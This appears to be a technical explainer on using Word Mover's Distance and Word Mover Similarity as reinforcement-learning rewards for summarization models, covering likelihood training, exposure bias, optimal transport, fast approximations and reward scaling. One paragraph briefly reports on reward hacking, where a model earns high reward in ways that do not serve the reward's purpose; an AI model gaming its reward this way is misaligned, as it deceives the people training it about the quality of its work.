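# Word Mover Similarity as a Reward for Training Text Generators

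## What it means to reward a text generator for matching a reference

Word Mover Similarity scores a machine-generated text by comparing it with a reference, usually a human-written text on the same matter. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the words of the two texts are closer in meaning. Researchers first used scores of this kind to grade finished systems. Since 2019 they have also used this one as a reward, a number that each generated text receives during training and that the training procedure pushes the model to increase. They have done so mostly for summarization, where a model condenses a news article into a few sentences and the reference is a human summary of the same article.

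### Writing one word at a time

A language model generates text one word at a time. At each step it takes in the source, such as an article, and the words written so far, and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program then picks either the most probable word or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The units are actually tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, but "word" will do for most purposes.

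The usual way to train such a model is likelihood training. Take an article and its reference summary. At each position in the summary, feed the model the reference words up to that point, then adjust its parameters a little so that the next reference word becomes more probable. Over a reference of T words this amounts to minimizing

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position t. Each term is zero when the model gives the reference word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

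During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). One odd word early on puts the model in a situation its training never covered, which makes the next word more likely to be odd too, and the errors accumulate.

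An obvious fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target. But this can train the model to repeat words. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. In the simplest model, each word is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, so a text of n words has no errors with probability $(1-e)^n$. For a 56-word summary and a 1% error rate, that is about 57%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the independence assumption fails for transformers, the network design behind current language models, because they process the whole preceding text at every step and can recover from an error.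 *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites one analysis that links exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation and another that questions how large the effect is in open-ended writing.

At least one paper has measured this effect directly. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one and set aside 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens each. It added up the divergence between the two models' predictions along each text, once with the reference words as the preceding text and once with the small model's own words. The gap between the two totals widened as the text got longer, so the effect is real in that setting, though it has less room to grow in a summary of two or three sentences. The remedy, training on a model's own outputs, is still in use. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies it to a system that searches for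 documents in several steps, where one wrong passage stays in the query for every later step.

A second complaint about likelihood training, which would hold even if exposure bias were negligible, is that the loss above depends only on the probability of the exact reference word. If the reference has "doctor" and the model puts most of its probability on "physician", the penalty is the same as if it had chosen "banana" with that probability. People judge a summary as a whole and don't mind a synonym.

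### Training on a score instead

Reinforcement learning offers a way to train on the whole text. The model writes a text by sampling from its own probabilities, some procedure scores the result, and training then makes well-scored texts more likely and badly scored ones less likely. In REINFORCE, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues adapted, the change to the model's parameters follows

$$(r - b)\,\nabla \log p(\text{text})$$

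Here r is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make this text more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the text's reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

With REINFORCE, any procedure that returns a number can serve as the reward, even if the score is not differentiable. Likelihood training works because its loss has a slope, meaning that a small change in a parameter changes the loss slightly. A count of matching words has no useful slope because it stays flat and then jumps when one word replaces another. REINFORCE requires only the slope of the text's probability, which always exists, and multiplies it by the score.

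Reinforcement learning doesn't work from scratch, though. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and a model that starts by writing at random will practically never produce one worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. They instead began with likelihood training, then applied reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each text, and extended it a few words at a time until it covered the entire text. Later work on Word Mover Similarity still normally starts with likelihood training.

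### Counting shared words: ROUGE and BLEU

The rewards in those 2015 experiments were ROUGE and BLEU, both of which count the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with its reference. ROUGE comes from summarization and mainly measures recall, or how much of the reference appears in the generated text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures the share of the generated text's sequences that also occur in the reference, with separate shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result for texts that are too short.

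Training on these scores raised them. On a headline-writing task, ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 with likelihood training to 16.2 with ROUGE-2 as the reward (both on a scale of 0 to 100). But the ROUGE-trained model had a BLEU of 5.8, compared with 8.2 for likelihood training alone and 9.3 for a model trained with BLEU as the reward. Raising one score can therefore lower another, even when both count shared words, so the reward should be chosen with some care. BLEU is still in use. *TensorBLEU* (2025) moves the calculation onto graphics processors, because computing it on an ordinary processor for every batch of outputs had slowed training down.

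*From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) gives a pair of sentences that shows the weakness of word counting. Suppose the reference is "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and a model produces "The President greets the press in Chicago". This is a fair paraphrase for a sentence from the Obama years, but the two share only "the" and "in". Word counting would therefore score it below a sentence that keeps nearly all of the reference's wording but contains a plain factual error.

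| Generated text | Reference words found | Reference word pairs found | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President greets the press in Chicago | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Obama speaks to the troops in Illinois | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.49 |

With either score as the reward, training would favour the second sentence by a wide margin.

Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues (2016) ran a milder version of this test in *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning*. Their reference caption described a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake. A candidate with "a man wearing a life jacket" in "a small boat" scored 0.45 on BLEU and 0.67 on ROUGE-L. When they changed "man" to "guy" and "jacket" to "vest", BLEU fell to 0.20 and ROUGE-L to 0.57. When they kept the candidate's words and only moved the phrase about the boat to the front of the sentence, ROUGE-L fell further, to 0.38.

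ROUGE-L scores for summaries are also sensitive to order. *Sentence Mover's Similarity* (Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith, 2019) gives an example using a human-written summary of a news story. Rearranging the summary's clauses without changing its meaning lowered its ROUGE-L score by 20%, while clumsily repeating phrases lowered it by 11%.

When the aim is to rank whole systems, a few hand-picked sentences prove little, and the accidents of wording may well average out over thousands of texts. In reinforcement learning, however, each score steers the model on one text, and a good paraphrase with a low score becomes less likely from then on. Averages can also mislead. Kilickaya and colleagues recall a 2015 captioning competition in which the best models beat the human captions on the automatic scores but lost to them when people did the judging.

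### Scoring closeness of meaning

To give credit for "press" where the reference has "media", a score needs some record of which words resemble each other, which word embeddings can supply. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The linguist J. R. Firth argued in 1957 that the words around a word characterize it. Word2vec, a program from 2013, turns this idea into a calculation. It goes through a large body of text and adjusts each word's numbers to better predict the neighbouring words. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together in the space.

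Kusner and colleagues used embeddings for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of text. Directions in such an embedding space also carry some meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "Germany" from the vector for "Berlin" and adding the vector for "France" gives a point near "Paris".

Word2vec gives each word a single position, so "club" has the same position whether it means a sandwich or a piece of golf equipment. Later embeddings such as ELMo and BERT use context to give each occurrence of a word its own position. The scores that follow can use either kind. In both, words are close when they are used in similar ways, even if their meanings differ. "Illinois" is close to "Chicago" because they appear in similar sentences, but a reader who wants to know where a speech took place may not accept one in place of the other.

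With embeddings, the comparison no longer depends on shared words. "Obama" can pair with "President", "speaks" with "greets", "media" with "press" and "Illinois" with "Chicago", and the short distances within these pairs show that the sentences are close. Synonyms still lower the score. In the life-jacket example, the two substitutions reduced the embedding-based similarity from 0.19 to 0.10, a proportionally larger drop than in ROUGE-L. Changing the word order did not affect the embedding-based similarity.

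In 2015 Kusner and colleagues defined Word Mover's Distance, the least total distance the words of one text must travel in embedding space to become the words of another. They used it to classify documents, and it beat all seven rival measures on six of eight collections. In a 2017 conference paper, Kilickaya and colleagues turned the distance into a similarity by taking exp(-WMD) and applied it to image captions. In 2019 Clark and colleagues adopted that conversion, added versions that move whole sentences, and used all of them as rewards for training summarization models. *Semantic Extractor-Paraphraser based Abstractive Summarization* (Jangra, Jain and colleagues, 2021) added two adjustable parameters to the conversion and used it to reward a system that picks sentences from an article and then rephrases them. Instead of using a reward, *Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Learning via Optimal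 Transport* (2019) builds a related distance directly into the training loss, on the argument that a model without a hand-made reward cannot overfit to one.

### The news articles behind the experiments

Both summarization studies used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a collection of online news articles. Researchers treat each article's bullet-point highlights as its reference summary. Clark and colleagues count 287,229 pairs of article and summary for training, 13,368 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop) and 11,490 for the final test. An article averages 781 tokens and a summary 56, so a model has to cut more than nine-tenths of the length. Some earlier work replaced the names of people and places with code numbers, but both studies kept the names.

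Each article comes with a single reference. In contrast, the image captioning data that Ranzato and colleagues used has five human captions per picture, and they scored each output against the best match of the five. A news summary that picks out different but equally important facts has no second reference to match, and a reward based on meaning can't help with that because the facts are different.

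The full procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the Word Mover's Distance between the generated summary and the reference.
2. Convert the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, so that a better match earns a higher number.
3. Train the model by reinforcement learning, with the similarity as the reward for each summary it samples.
4. Check the summaries with human readers and with scores that played no part in the training, because a rising reward doesn't by itself mean that the text has improved.

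## Computing the distance between the generated text and the reference

Word Mover's Distance (WMD) gives each word a mass equal to its share of the text, so a word that makes up a quarter of the text gets 0.25, and the masses in each text add up to 1. The generated text's masses are then moved to the positions of the reference's words in embedding space. Each move adds the mass times the distance it travels, and WMD is the smallest possible total.

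Call the generated text A and the reference B. Let $d_{A,i}$ be the frequency of word i in A, $d_{B,j}$ the frequency of word j in B, and $x_i$ the embedding of word i. The cost of travel between two words is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, $c(i,j) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$. A table T records the plan: $T_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from word i to word j. Then

$$\text{WMD}(A,B) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(i,j)$$

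$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = d_{A,i} \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = d_{B,j} \;\text{ for every } j$$

T has a row for each word of the generated text and a column for each word of the reference. The row condition makes each generated word send out all of its mass. The column condition makes each reference word receive exactly its share, which prevents all the mass from going to one or two nearby reference words.

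This is a linear program: the quantity to be minimized and the conditions are all weighted sums, and standard solvers find the exact minimum. Kusner and colleagues trace the problem to Gaspard Monge's 1781 work on moving earth, and computer vision researchers used the "earth mover's distance" to compare images before it was applied to word embeddings. Mathematicians call the general subject optimal transport.

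### A worked example

Suppose the reference is the headline "Snow closes schools" and the model writes "Schools shut". Each reference word has a mass of 1/3 and each generated word a mass of 1/2. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough here. Put "schools" at (0, 0), "snow" at (0, 0.5), "shut" at (1.2, 0.5) and "closes" at (1.2, 0.9). The travel distances are then:

| Generated word | to "snow" (1/3) | to "closes" (1/3) | to "schools" (1/3) |
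|---|---|---|---|
| "schools" (1/2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "shut" (1/2) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The word "schools" has a weight of 1/2 in the generated text but only 1/3 in the reference. The remaining 1/6 must move to other words in the reference, even though "schools" matches exactly.

To find the best plan, compare the two possible suppliers of each reference word. Supplying the reference's "schools" from the generated "schools" is 1.3 cheaper than supplying it from "shut". For "snow" the saving is 0.7, and for "closes" there is a loss of 1.1. So "schools" should fill its own counterpart first and send the leftover 1/6 to "snow". That leaves "shut" to send 1/3 to "closes" and 1/6 to "snow":

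$$\text{WMD} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1.2) \approx 0.417$$

About two-thirds of this total comes from moving weight to "snow", which has no counterpart in the generated headline. Leaving something out therefore increases the distance more here than replacing "closes" with "shut". Applying exp(-WMD) would give a similarity of about 0.66.

### Choices to make before the calculation

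The formula leaves several things open, and published scores under the same name can differ because of them.

**Embeddings.** Kusner and colleagues used word2vec embeddings from Google News text and tried four other sets. When they sorted Amazon reviews by product type, the error rate was 7.2% with the Google News embeddings and 13.9% with embeddings from a much smaller collection of machine-learning papers. A word with no embedding has no position, so the program has to discard it. Kusner and colleagues suspect that discarding words hurt their results on medical abstracts, which are full of technical terms. In news, the words likely to be discarded are unusual names.

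Clark and colleagues compared GloVe's fixed embeddings, which have 300 numbers per word, with ELMo's contextual embeddings, which have 1,024. With ELMo, each occurrence of a word is a separate item with its own mass. The choice of embeddings did not significantly affect how well the scores agreed with human ratings, and Clark and colleagues used GloVe for the rewards. In *MoverScore*, Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) preferred contextual embeddings because fixed ones carry no information about word order. Their score applies the same linear program to BERT vectors and can move pairs of adjacent words instead of single words.

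**Stop words and punctuation.** In "The President greets the press in Chicago", three of the seven words are "the" or "in", and together they would hold 3/7 of the mass. Kusner and colleagues drop these stop words, which leaves four words with 0.25 each. Clark and colleagues drop punctuation as well. With ELMo, they drop both only after computing the embeddings, so a stop word can still influence its neighbours' vectors. Dropping stop words also hides any mistake a model makes in them, such as a missing "not" if the list includes that word. Zhao and colleagues keep all the words but weight them by inverse document frequency, which is high for words that occur in few texts, so "the" still counts a little.

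Some implementations scale every embedding to length 1 before measuring distances. Two words whose vectors are at right angles, which is typical of unrelated words, are then about 1.41 apart. No two words can be more than 2 apart, so WMD can't exceed 2 either. Kusner and colleagues scaled their vectors this way without mentioning it in their paper. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, discovered this while debugging. All the vectors in the released data had length 1, and only vectors of that length reproduced the published accuracy.

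The summarization studies seem not to have scaled their word vectors to length 1. Jangra and colleagues report an average distance of 2.894 between one set of sentences, and Clark and colleagues illustrate their method with distances from 3.7 to 7.6, all too large for vectors of length 1. Leaving the vectors unscaled may have hurt their results. Sato and colleagues cite *Word Rotator's Distance* (2020) for the finding that scaling improves WMD on tests of sentence similarity, and they expect the same in document classification, though they did not run that comparison in full.

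Clark and colleagues compare the entire generated summary with the entire reference, so a word can be matched with words anywhere in the reference. Jangra and colleagues compare each generated sentence with the reference sentence in the same position. Scoring each sentence separately makes it easier to tell which sentences are poor, but a summary with the right facts in a different order scores lower.

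### The cost of an exact answer

The running time of exact solvers grows quickly with text length. Kusner and colleagues give the best average running time as $O(p^3 \log p)$, where p is the number of distinct words. By that formula, comparing texts with 400 distinct words takes roughly 4,000 times as long as comparing texts with 30. A 56-token news summary takes relatively little time to compare, and splitting it into sentences reduces the time further.

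But training requires many scores. Clark and colleagues score two summaries for each training article, so one pass through the training data requires computing 574,458 distances. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer training algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and needs a reward for each output (*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, 2026). With groups of eight, the same pass would require about 2.3 million distances.

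Kusner and colleagues offer a faster substitute that drops one of the two conditions, the requirement that the columns add up. The best plan then moves all of each generated word's mass to the nearest reference word. The resulting value can never be higher than the true WMD, because the true plan is still allowed. Computing it takes only the pairwise distances and the smallest entry in each row, so the time grows with $p^2$.

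In the headline example, this gives 0.2. If we instead drop the condition on the rows, each reference word takes all its weight from the nearest generated word, and the result is 0.3. Relaxed WMD is the larger of the two, so here it is 0.3, while the exact distance is 0.417.

Taking the larger number is important. If the model wrote only the word "schools", the version with free columns would give a distance of 0, a perfect score. The version with free rows would give 0.67, which is the exact distance in this case.

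The distance between the average positions of the two texts' words is a bound that is even faster to compute. It is 0.29 in the example and is usually much looser than Relaxed WMD.

Kusner and colleagues used these bounds to find the documents nearest to a given one, ruling out up to 95% of some collections without computing an exact distance. A reward has only one reference and nothing to rule out, so a bound would have to replace the exact distance. Their results suggest that Relaxed WMD could do this. When it was used directly for classification, its average error relative to plain word counts was 0.45, compared with 0.42 for exact WMD. BERTScore does much the same with contextual embeddings, pairing each word with its most similar counterpart instead of solving for the best overall plan.

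Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, keeps both conditions and changes what the plan minimizes:

$$\min_{T} \; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(i,j) \; - \; \frac{1}{\lambda}\, h(T), \qquad h(T) = -\sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \log T_{ij}$$

Here h is the entropy of the plan, which is high when the plan spreads mass over many pairs of words. The parameter λ sets how much the spreading counts, and a large λ brings the plan close to the exact one. With this extra term, the best plan always has the form

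$$T_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-\lambda c(i,j)}\, v_j$$

so the only unknowns are one multiplier $u_i$ for each row and one multiplier $v_j$ for each column. The algorithm begins with the table of $e^{-\lambda c(i,j)}$, in which nearby words have the largest entries. It rescales the rows to match the generated text's frequencies, then the columns to match the reference's. Fixing the columns disturbs the rows, so it goes back and forth until the numbers settle, an alternation that *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) also describes. In the headline example, λ = 2 gives a distance of 0.47, and λ = 10 comes within 0.001 of the exact value.

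The rescaling uses only multiplication and division, which graphics processors do very fast. On large random problems, Cuturi found the method more than 100,000 times as fast as exact solvers on the same ordinary processor, and roughly ten times faster again on a graphics card. Summaries are far smaller problems, so the speedup for them is smaller. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, later proved that the method can approximate the exact distance in time nearly proportional to the size of the cost table.

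This faster method is less accurate. On images of handwritten digits, Cuturi's distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even for large λ. The distance from a text to itself is also slightly above zero, because every pair of words receives some mass, so a perfect copy of the reference would receive slightly less than the maximum reward. Overestimating every distance by 10% would not change the ranking of a model's summaries, but an error that varied between summaries could change which ones training reinforces. Neither Cuturi nor Kusner and colleagues tested their approximations as rewards.

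Kusner and colleagues considered Cuturi's method but decided against it. Its main advantage is that it can compare one text with many others in a single batch, but the batch needs a shared list of words, which is enormous for a large document collection. This objection is weaker for GRPO, because eight summaries of 56 tokens and one reference contain at most 504 distinct words. All eight summaries are also compared with the same reference, so Cuturi's batch calculation applies.

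### Moving sentences instead of words

Clark and colleagues criticized WMD for longer texts because it is slow to compute and because a bag of words doesn't record which words belong together. For example, with fixed embeddings, the WMD between "The mayor resigned. The actor married." and "The mayor married. The actor resigned." is zero because they contain exactly the same words.

Sentence Mover's Similarity (SMS) solves the same linear program with sentences as the items that move. The position of a sentence is the average of its words' embeddings, which did better in their preliminary tests than other ways of combining them. Its mass is its share of the text's words:

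$$d_{A,i} = \frac{\text{number of words in sentence } i}{\text{number of words in } A}$$

A six-word sentence carries twice the mass of a three-word sentence. Clark and colleagues also tried giving every sentence the same mass, but this worked less well. In the example of the mayor and the actor, the average for "mayor" and "resigned" differs from the average for "mayor" and "married", so the distance is no longer zero. The table T also shrinks to about four rows and four columns for a typical news summary and takes almost no time to solve.

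SMS still ignores word order within a sentence, since an average is the same in any order. When both texts are single sentences, SMS uses only the distance between their average positions, which is the loosest of the bounds above. For "Schools shut", this distance is 0.29 instead of 0.417. Averaging can hide errors in single words.

Sentence and Word Mover's Similarity (S+WMS) puts words and sentences into one program. Half of the mass goes to the words and half to the sentences:

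$$d_{A,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{count of word } i}{2\,|A|} & \text{if } i \text{ is a word} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{length of sentence } i}{2\,|A|} & \text{if } i \text{ is a sentence} \end{cases}$$

where |A| is the number of words in A. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with "The family is on a picnic. They have fun." and "The children eat lunch and play in the park." Without stop words, the first text has three words left: "family", "picnic" and "fun". Each has a mass of 1/6, the picnic sentence has 1/3 and the other sentence has 1/6. A sentence may travel to a word, and in their illustration "They have fun." goes partly to "play". The words of a sentence don't have to follow it to the same place.

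In Clark and colleagues' test of a summary with clumsily repeated phrases, the repetition lowered the word-based similarity by 1%, the sentence-based similarity (SMS) by 11%, and the combination of the two (S+WMS) by 5%. Over 2,085 machine-written summaries, however, S+WMS ranked the texts almost exactly as the word-based score did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.73 for SMS, so replacing words with sentences changed the rankings much more than adding sentences did.

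Zhao and colleagues use the similar name "Sentence Mover's Distance" for the distance between two vectors, each representing a whole text, so there is no transport plan to solve for.

### How much WMD adds to counting words

Sato and colleagues questioned whether WMD's extra computation helps much. They reran the 2015 experiments in which Kusner and colleagues compared WMD with raw word counts. In these experiments, a program classifies a document by finding the training documents nearest to it and taking their most common label. Raw counts depend on length, so a long and a short article about the same football match are far apart by that measure. WMD avoids this by first converting counts into shares of the text, but the same conversion can be used when comparing word counts directly.

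Sato and colleagues divided each word's count by the total for its text and measured the distance between two texts by adding up the absolute differences between these shares. They also removed duplicate documents. Of the 9,152 medical abstracts, 3,116 had at least one exact copy, sometimes with a different label. Errors in the table are averaged over eight collections and scaled so that word shares have an error of 1 on the same data.

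| Method | Relative error, original data | Relative error, duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw word counts | 3.93 | 4.04 |
| Word shares | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WMD | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Word shares, rare words weighted up | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| WMD, rare words weighted up | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Most of the improvement over raw counts comes from dividing by length, which takes almost no computation. The embeddings and the linear program together improve the result by another 8%, or 5% without the duplicates. Giving rare words more weight helps more than these two additions do.

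The two methods are also more closely related than they look. Sato and colleagues prove that the distance between word shares is a WMD in which every pair of different words is exactly 2 apart. In the headline example, "Schools shut" and "Snow closes schools" have 1/3 of their mass in common, so the other 2/3 has to move a distance of 2, which gives a WMD of 1.33. Adding up the differences between the shares also gives 1.33.

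Real embeddings come close to this extreme, because in 300 dimensions most vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. In word2vec, "Obama" is 1.174 from "President" and 1.342 from "band". These distances differ by only about an eighth, although a reader would call the first pair related and the second unrelated. Identical words have a distance of 0, so "band greets" is closer to "Obama greets" (0.67) than "President speaks" is (1.08). GloVe embeddings, which Clark and colleagues used for their rewards, showed much the same pattern.

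For the reference "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois", WMD ranks the false "Obama speaks to the troops in Illinois" above the fair paraphrase "The President greets the press in Chicago", as BLEU did. Without stop words, the false sentence differs from the reference in one word out of four. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so its WMD is at most 0.5. For the paraphrase, moving "Obama" to "President" and "speaks" to "greets" already contributes 0.54 to the distance, before "media" and "Illinois" are counted.

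WMD keeps an advantage over word counting when texts share few words with the reference. Kusner and colleagues compared two sentences with "The President greets the press in Chicago". "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" was at a distance of 1.07 and "The band gave a concert in Japan" at 1.63. Word counting rates the two equally because, without stop words, neither shares a word with the reference. This advantage may matter more for training than for classification, since a model can still learn which of its samples were closer to the reference when none of them use its wording.

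WMD's resemblance to word counting is partly useful, because exact matches are good evidence that two texts are about the same thing. When Sato and colleagues reduced the embeddings to five dimensions, WMD stopped behaving like a word count, but its relative error rose from 0.92 to 1.77.

The 5% and 8% come from classifying documents, so they don't carry over directly to scoring summaries. Clark and colleagues' data give a more relevant comparison. On their machine-written summaries, the rank correlation between the word-based similarity and ROUGE-L was 0.70 with GloVe and 0.77 with ELMo, so contextual embeddings brought the score closer to word matching.

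## Converting the distance into a similarity between 0 and 1

A smaller Word Mover's Distance (WMD) means a better match, but reinforcement learning maximizes the reward, so a reward based on WMD must rise as the distance falls. Negating the distance is enough. *WMD tutorial.ipynb*, a guide to the Python library Gensim, defines the library's similarity scores as the negative distance, and REINFORCE could use those scores unchanged. Clark and colleagues and Jangra and colleagues instead converted the distance into a score between 0 and 1.

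### What a bounded score is good for

WMD has no upper limit unless the embeddings impose one, so subtracting it from 1 gives a negative similarity when the distance exceeds 1. Vrbanec (2023) asked about this conversion on Gensim's mailing list, in *Word Mover's Distance in Gensim (semi-normalized results?)*. Another user, Gordon Mohr, replied that WMD has no built-in maximum of 1 or 2.

With an unbounded reward, one terrible text can outweigh many ordinary ones in a training batch. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Nemotron-Cascade* with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score outputs. For each group of outputs, they subtracted the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and applied tanh, which maps any number to between -1 and 1. This extended stable training from 550 to 950 steps with a small reward model, but training was stable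 without it when the reward model was about ten times larger.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower ceiling on the reward also reduces reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in ways that don't serve the reward's purpose. This finding gives limited support for converting WMD, because negative distance already has a ceiling of 0, which only a perfect match reaches, and its outliers are all on the low side.

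Bounds are more useful when the reward has several parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their embeddings cover both languages, so a text that mixes the two can still score well. They therefore added a second reward, which is 1 if the text keeps to the right language and 0 if it mixes languages:

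$$R = 1.5\,R_{\text{similarity}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{language}}$$

Both parts of the reward run from 0 to 1, so the effect of the weights is easy to see. A mixed-language text scores at most 1.5, and a text in the right language scores at least 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the language check as a hard constraint, but a high similarity can outweigh a failed check. A mixed-language text with a similarity of 0.9 scores 1.35, more than the 1.30 for a text in the right language with a similarity of 0.2. If the reward used negative WMD instead of the similarity, the effect of the same weights would depend on the scale of the embeddings.

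*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) rescales a similarity between computer programs to match its other rewards. The reward is twice the similarity, with a minimum of 0.5, so every program with a similarity below 0.25 receives a reward of 0.5.

A bounded score also helps with failures such as empty output. WMD is undefined when there are no words to move, but 0 is a natural similarity to assign.

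If similarity always decreases as distance increases, the conversion keeps the order of the texts, so the best of several summaries of one article stays the best. But the conversion can change how models compare on average, because it changes the gaps between scores. If one model's two summaries are at distances of 1 and 5 from their references, and another's are both at 3, the average distance is 3 for both models. With exp(-WMD), the first model averages 0.187 and the second 0.050, because the close match raises the first model's average far more than the poor match lowers it.

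### The formula and its properties

Write W for WMD. The original Word Mover Similarity (WMS), as Clark and colleagues used it, is exp(-W). The formula that Jangra and colleagues used has two parameters, a and b:

$$r = \frac{a+1}{a+e^{bW}}$$

Here b is positive, and a is usually 0 or more. When W = 0, the exponential equals 1 and the numerator and denominator are both a + 1, so a perfect match gives r = 1 whatever the value of a. As W grows, the exponential grows without limit and r falls towards 0.

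Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives 1/e^W, which is exp(-W), the original WMS. Setting a = 1 gives

$$r = \frac{2}{1+e^{bW}} = 1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{bW}{2}\right)$$

This curve is half of the tanh curve that Wang and colleagues use, turned upside down and centred on a perfect match instead of the group's average reward.

To find the distance at which the score has dropped to one half, set r = 1/2. Then a + e^{bW} = 2(a + 1), so e^{bW} = a + 2 and

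$$W_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(a+2)}{b}$$

The slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dr}{dW} = -\,\frac{b\,(a+1)\,e^{bW}}{(a+e^{bW})^2}$$

which equals -b/(a + 1) at W = 0. To find where the curve is steepest, write u for e^{bW}. The slope is then proportional to u/(a + u)², which is largest at u = a. But u starts at 1 and only increases with distance. If a is 1 or less, the curve is therefore steepest at a perfect match and flattens from there. If a is above 1, the curve is S-shaped: it starts with a gentle slope, becomes steepest at its inflection point, W = ln(a)/b, and then flattens.

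For any positive a, the formula is a stretched version of the sigmoid, the standard S-shaped function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$:

$$r = \frac{a+1}{a}\,\sigma(\ln a - bW)$$

### What a and b do

Doubling the parameter b has the same effect as doubling every distance, so a suitable b depends on how large the distances between the embeddings are. For the sentences about Obama in Illinois and the President in Chicago, Gensim's tutorial gives a distance of 3.37, or 1.02 after scaling all vectors to length 1. (The tutorial says the downloaded vectors already had length 1, but then scaling would not have changed the distance.) The similarity exp(-W) is 0.034 before scaling and 0.361 after it. A b of about 0.30 would give 0.361 from the unscaled distance.

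Unit-length vectors also narrow the range of possible scores. They limit WMD to at most 2, so exp(-W) never drops below 0.135. With the values that Jangra and colleagues chose, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score would never drop below 0.538, leaving more than half of the range from 0 to 1 unused.

The parameter a controls how much small distances lower the score. With b = 1, a distance of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.095 if a is 0 but only by 0.010 if a is 9. With a large a, close paraphrases therefore score almost as high as exact copies, and most of the drop in reward happens at larger distances.

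When a text is far enough from the reference that e^{bW} is much larger than a, the formula is close to (a + 1)e^{-bW}. Raising a then multiplies all the scores in this range by roughly the same factor, and only b changes how fast they fall.

### The two published settings

The table compares exp(-W) with Jangra and colleagues' setting. The "gain" columns show how much the score rises if a summary moves 0.1 closer to its reference.

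| Distance W | exp(-W) | Gain | a = 1, b = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 0.417 | 0.659 | 0.069 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| 1.775 | 0.169 | 0.0178 | 0.583 | 0.0209 |
| 2.894 | 0.055 | 0.0058 | 0.381 | 0.0157 |
| 4.34 | 0.013 | 0.0014 | 0.205 | 0.0094 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.095 | 0.0046 |

The distance of 0.417 is from the two-word headline "Schools shut". The next two distances are averages from a test in which Jangra and colleagues gave a model two article sentences to merge into one. The output was 1.775 from the more similar sentence and 2.894 from the other, which they took as a sign that the model had mostly paraphrased one sentence and neglected the other.

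The distance of 4.34 is the closest to those that occur when training a summarization model. Clark and colleagues report an average WMS of 13.02 for their model before reinforcement learning, but they multiply their scores by 1,000. The actual average is about 0.013, which corresponds to a distance of 4.34. The average distance was probably somewhat larger, because close matches contribute most to an average of exp(-W).

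When the distance W is below about 1.5, reducing it raises the similarity more with exp(-W) than with a = 1 and b = 0.5. At a distance of 4.34, exp(-W) is almost flat, and the same reduction raises the similarity about seven times as much with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

For example, Clark and colleagues' data include two machine-written summaries, one about the police commissioner in Baltimore after Freddie Gray's death and a repetitive one about chocolate bars with politicians' faces on them. Their WMS scores are 0.0214 and 0.0051, which correspond to distances of 3.84 and 5.28. The scores differ by only 0.016, although the first summary is much closer to its reference. Jangra and colleagues' setting would give 0.255 and 0.133, a difference of 0.122.

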